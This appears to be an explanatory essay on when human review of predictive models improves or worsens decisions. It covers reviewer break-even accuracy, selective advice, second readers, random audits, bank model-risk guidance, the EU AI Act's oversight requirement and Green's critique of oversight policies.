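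Reviewing the reasoning can also increase overreliance if the reviewer treats following the model as proof of good reasoning. The psychiatrist could then defend admitting the 80 patients with a 3% risk by saying she followed the model, but would have to justify each decision to send one home. She would do better with a reviewer who asked what information she had that the model lacked. Lee and colleagues cite work by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock showing that accountability can reduce or increase bias, depending on the conditions under which people expect to justify themselves.

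Review can make people rely on a model less if they think using it looks bad. Almog and colleagues cite two experiments by Almog (2025). In one, people disregarded AI recommendations out of concern for their image, even though other people's opinions did not affect their pay. In the other, workers used AI less and performed worse when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Following a recommendation protects someone from blame only if the reviewer thinks a competent person would have followed it.

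### Doctors and liability

For doctors, the reviewer may be a court. McLaughlin and Spiess describe the legal standard in malpractice cases as a test of reasoning. A doctor whose procedure harmed a patient has to show that she did not "deviate from accepted norms of practice in the medical community". A doctor using a model therefore has to consider how its advice relates to those norms.

If a model recommends the usual treatment, following it should be legally safer for the doctor, because she can cite both the norm and the advice. If she rejects it and the patient suffers, she has to explain why she departed from both. A recommendation for an unusual treatment puts her in a harder position, because she departs from accepted practice if she follows it and leaves a record of advice that might have saved the patient if she rejects it. If using such models became accepted practice, ignoring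 one could also count as a departure.

The source of a recommendation probably matters too. Kentucky's judges could point to a law passed by elected legislators. A doctor who follows a model that her hospital bought from a start-up has a weaker defence, especially if nobody at the hospital tested it.

McLaughlin and Spiess expect doctors to face more blame for rejecting a warning than for rejecting reassurance. An unnecessary test might annoy an insurer but is unlikely to cause an outcry or a lawsuit. They give this as a reason for their assumptions but do not test it. Albright quotes a school therapist who felt the same pressure when software labelled someone high risk: "you're just going to let them go?" A therapist under that pressure may follow the model's warnings much more readily than its reassurances, even if both are equally accurate.

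## Which review procedures catch wrong forecasts?

Review can change people's initial decisions and also correct mistakes before they do harm. Suppose a model answers yes or no, and a reviewer who checks every answer reverses 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. Whether she improves the results depends on the model's accuracy.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers she corrects, per 100 | Right answers she spoils, per 100 | Accuracy after review |
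|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 8 | 84% |
| 86% | 8.4 | 8.6 | about 86% |
| 95% | 3 | 9.5 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 9.9 | 89.7% |

If a hospital replaces a model that is 80% accurate with one that is 95% accurate and keeps the same reviewer, she will start to do more harm than good, even though she is as skilled as before.

### The break-even condition

If the model's accuracy is a, and the reviewer reverses a share c of its wrong answers and a share s of its right ones, she corrects c(1 − a) of all answers and spoils sa. Review therefore improves accuracy only when a < c/(c + s), which is about 86% when c = 0.6 and s = 0.1. If the model is 95% accurate and c is still 0.6, the reviewer must reverse less than about 3% of its right answers for review to help.

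Correcting a wrong answer may matter more or less than spoiling a right one. Suppose a share a of the model's answers are right, and review corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones. If each correction prevents a harm M and each spoiled answer causes a harm N, review helps when a/(1 − a) < (c/s) × (M/N). The psychiatrist considers self-harm as bad as 20 admissions, so admitting a patient who would have harmed himself prevents a net harm equal to 19 admissions, and admitting one who would not causes a harm equal to one admission. With the same reversal rates, reviewing the model's advice to send patients home is worthwhile if more than about 0.9% of them would harm themselves. Reviewing its advice to admit is worthwhile only if fewer than 24% of those patients would harm themselves at home. If a hospital's model recommends admission only at very high risk,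 the hospital should therefore review only the patients the model would send home.

The share of wrong forecasts a reviewer catches is unlikely to stay fixed. If the model improves, its remaining mistakes will probably be harder to spot, so the share may fall. People may also change their initial decisions when they expect to be corrected, as Almog and colleagues found among tennis officials. An organisation should therefore measure accuracy after review begins.

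### Judging before seeing the forecast

The simplest procedure is for people to record their own judgement before they see the model's, as the supervisor in the biopsy example could. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) tested this with 1,096 online participants, who estimated the risk that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. One group worked alone. The other groups made a first estimate and could revise it if they were then shown an algorithm's estimate. Depending on the group, the algorithm's estimate appeared in every case, in some cases, or only when it was likely to help.

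| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Brier score | False alarms, as a share of defendants who complied | Misses, as a share of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.281 | 53% | 36% |
| Always | 0.230 | 38% | 42% |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.245 | 39% | 44% |
| When a second model expected it to help | 0.219 | 23% | 51% |

In an earlier experiment that Noti and Chen cite, people predicted most accurately when they made their own judgment first and then always saw the algorithm's estimate. But they still rejected a lot of good advice. The algorithm alone scored about 0.20, and participants who always saw its estimate accepted it only 31% of the time.

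The selective version in the last row worked better. Noti and Chen trained the second model on 6,250 earlier predictions to identify cases where the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person. The model showed the advice in 37% of cases, and its choice of whether to show it was correct 74% of the time. When the advice was shown, participants accepted it 74% of the time. The designs in the previous section withheld advice when the algorithm was uncertain, whereas this one also uses the answer the person has just given.

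Selective advice led to fewer false alarms but more misses than constant advice. About 30% of defendants in the study's source data broke their release terms. At that rate, selective advice would produce about 106 fewer false alarms and about 28 more misses per 1,000 defendants. It would be the worse choice for anyone who considers a miss more than 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

The participants were also amateurs who forecast poorly. At the same 30% rate, guessing 30% for every defendant would score about 0.21, better than any group in the table. Professionals with their own information might respond differently. To train the second model, an organisation would also need hundreds of past cases with human estimates, model estimates and known outcomes, and few organisations have them.

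### A second independent reader

Another option is to have a person and a model judge each case separately and call in a second person only if the two disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this with the usual arrangement, in which one person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. They used ten datasets, which covered subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake videos and rearrest. Calling in a second person when the two disagreed did better in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

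| When the first person and the AI disagreed | One person decides after seeing the advice | A second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases): final decision follows it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases): final decision rejects it | 80% | 47% |

The usual arrangement caught more of the AI's mistakes but introduced more errors than it corrected. If people who agreed with the AI at first did not change their minds, these averages imply that in every 100 cases, people who saw its advice corrected about 10 of its mistakes and replaced about 14 of its right answers with wrong ones. The tie-breaker did each about 6 times. On average, the second reader roughly matched the AI alone, while people who saw its advice did worse.

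In theory two readers should do better than this. If each is right 75% of the time and their errors are independent of each other's and the model's, both will reject a wrong answer 56% of the time (0.75²) and a right one 6% of the time (0.25²). Overruling the model when both reject its answer would then improve any model that is less than 90% accurate. A single reader who replaced the model's answers with her own would improve only a model that is less than 75% accurate. But errors are rarely independent. People in these studies were right about 69% of the time by themselves, yet the tie-breaker was right in only 47% of the cases where the AI had erred and the first person had not. Cases that are hard for the AI seem to be hard for people too.

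The second reader was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. If the first reader and the model disagreed in a third of cases, 1,000 decisions would take about 330 extra readings and produce about 45 more right answers than ordinary advice. Because the second reader sees only a minority of cases, a hospital could give the job to its best diagnostician. The procedure did worse than advice with an explanation in three of 16 comparisons, all in a task where unaided people could barely tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. Berger and colleagues built their results from judgements that people had already made separately. A real second reader who knows that the first reader and the model disagree may judge differently.

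### Approval and written reasons

Some agencies let staff override a model only with a supervisor's approval or a written reason. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has required both for its child-welfare hotline. Approval is itself a review, and its value depends on how well the supervisor tells right overrides from wrong ones. Suppose staff make 100 overrides, 40 right and 60 wrong. Without review, the agency would have a net loss of 20 correct decisions. A supervisor who approves 80% of the right overrides and 50% of the wrong ones lets through 32 right and 30 wrong, for a net gain of 2. If she approved only 60% of the right ones, the agency would have a net loss of 6 and would do better to ban overrides.

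*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that hotline staff overrode wrong scores more often than correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval. This is reassuring, but it does not show that requiring approval improved the overrides. Showing that would require a comparison with similar staff who did not need approval.

The main weakness of supervisor approval is that supervisors see only the cases in which staff rejected the model. If staff accept a wrong score, nobody looks at it again. The extra work of seeking approval gives staff another reason to accept the score, besides protecting their reputations by following a recommendation. An agency could reduce both problems by also sending the supervisor a random sample of accepted scores.

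Requiring a written reason only for overrides has the same drawback, and the reason can become a formality. Kentucky's judges could reject a recommendation by writing "flight risk". Reasons may be more useful later, when the outcomes are known. A shop can't judge a kind of adjustment from one case, but it could compare 50 forecasts that managers raised because of a promotion with 50 that they raised because of a rumour, and stop allowing the kind that made forecasts worse.

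### Errors that show only in aggregate

Someone reviewing a single case can notice that an arrest record belongs to another person, that a score makes no sense, or that the model lacks an important fact, but not that a forecast of 20% should have been 10%. To find that kind of error, or errors that affect one subgroup or arise as a hospital's patients change, reviewers have to compare the model's forecasts with outcomes across many cases.

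Comparing total forecasts with total outcomes can catch errors that reviewing forecasts one at a time misses. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 5,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, so the bank expects about 100 defaults, but 150 occur. If defaults were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 20. A loan officer could have read all 5,000 files and found every forecast reasonable, but anyone who compared the totals would see the problem. Defaults tend to rise together in a recession, so the excess might not mean that the model is permanently wrong, but the bank would still need to know about it.

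### Random audits

A record can mislead if it includes only cases that already looked suspicious. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this problem for SNAP, the American food-benefit programme, and counted how many jurisdictions would reach a target under two review procedures. In one, reviewers checked only the payments that an AI system had flagged as likely errors. In the other, they also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

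| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Flagged cases only | Flagged cases and ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the study's main assumption | 17 | 25 |
| All of them | 21 | 27 |

Ordinary review combined with a weaker AI system did better than an AI system that worked alone and caught every error it could detect, because some types of error were invisible to the AI. The figures depend on the researchers' assumptions about those errors. In the combined procedure, flagged cases got no further review, so if a reviewer failed to correct a flagged error, nobody else would find it.

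Random audits can also provide the numbers for the break-even condition. If auditors find that a model was right in 95 of 100 randomly chosen cases, its true accuracy is probably above 90%, so the reviewer who breaks even at 86% is probably doing harm. But the sample contains only five mistakes, too few to show whether she catches 60% of the model's mistakes or 30%. The auditors would need about 1,000 cases to collect 50 mistakes. They could instead give her old cases with known answers and include more model mistakes than usual, though she might become more suspicious if she noticed.

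Auditing a forecast means following a random sample of cases until their outcomes are known, because an auditor cannot work out a patient's true risk from a file the way she can recalculate a benefit payment. As in the biopsy example, following the sample may require acting against the model's advice in some cases.

### Effective challenge

Banks have the most developed rules for reviewing a model as a whole. In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance known as SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. This depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. The challenge is weaker if a reviewer's bonus depends on the model's launch, if the reviewer doesn't understand the statistics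 well enough to find faults, or if managers can ignore the findings.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps effective challenge, for which reviewers should have expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change. Validation generally comes before a model's first use.

| Part of validation | What validators do | Errors it can find |
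|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Examine the design, data and assumptions, or compare the model with others | A model built on the wrong population or a bad assumption |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare forecasts with what happened | Poor calibration, such as the bank's 50 extra defaults |
| Ongoing monitoring | Check whether performance changes with products, clients or markets | A model that was good when new and has since got worse |

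If a bank urgently needs a model before validation is finished, the guidance suggests limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. Under the guidance, banks should also consider the risk that several models sharing the same data or assumptions will fail together. They should validate models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code secret.

The 2026 guidance is weaker than this list suggests. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, although they can still act on illegal or unsafe practices. It does not cover generative AI, such as language models, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information on banks' use of AI. For now, a bank that uses a language model to forecast defaults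 must decide for itself how to validate the forecasts.

The guidance describes good practice but gives no evidence that validated models forecast better. Still, validation is the only procedure here that lets reviewers reject a bad model before anyone relies on it, although outcomes analysis at that stage has to use past data.

### The EU's human-oversight requirement

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, developers will have to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent people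 must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties are not yet in force. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system already in use by the relevant date will generally have to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

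A system could meet every item on Article 14's list and still get worse results with a person in charge than without one. A reviewer may understand a model's limits, know about automation bias and use her power to override the model. But if the model is 95% accurate and she reverses 10% of its right answers, she adds more errors than she could correct. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement for effective oversight. Auditors can use a checklist to confirm that an override button exists, but to find out whether oversight works, they have to measure how often overseers reverse wrong and right outputs.

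### Green's critique

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 stressed human discretion and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. None of these seven defined "meaningful", and Green found little reason in the evidence to expect any of the three approaches to work.

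He argues that overseers have an almost impossible job. Governments adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to judge when an algorithm is wrong, which is harder than making a prediction. Police in London, for example, overestimated by a factor of three the accuracy of matches from a facial recognition system. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) also supports his argument with evidence from bail decisions, where risk recommendations did not significantly improve a judge's decisions and the judge's overrides were not reliably correct.

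Green also argues that people accept flawed tools because they are promised human oversight. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing despite concerns about its accuracy and fairness, partly because judges could override it. The court then upheld a sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it doesn't change any sentences, and needs to be good enough to justify the changes if it does.

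Oversight can also move blame away from the people who chose the tool. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have done better, but they had not decided to buy the system.

As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision and that staff can oversee it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, much as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the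 algorithm. This would move much of the review from single decisions to the tool and its record, where many forecast errors are easier to find.

Some overseers do detect wrong scores, as the child-welfare staff did after a software fault. This is the best reply to Green, who acknowledges the child-welfare study but cites another in which a model's errors made experts' judgements worse. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the research as mixed overall, with inconsistent benefits from training and from showing how confident a system is.

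Both findings can be true, because a corrupted score may clash with the rest of the file, while ordinary errors have no such sign. An agency therefore has good reason to keep a person who can stop a faulty system, but it should not rely on that person to make an inaccurate system safe.

The reply does not answer Green's point about blame. It fits his proposal fairly well, since an agency could use evidence like the hotline's to justify human oversight. His proposal also needs testing by the same standard, because an elected council may be no better than a caseworker at judging whether a model is calibrated unless someone independent has checked the model's record and can explain it.
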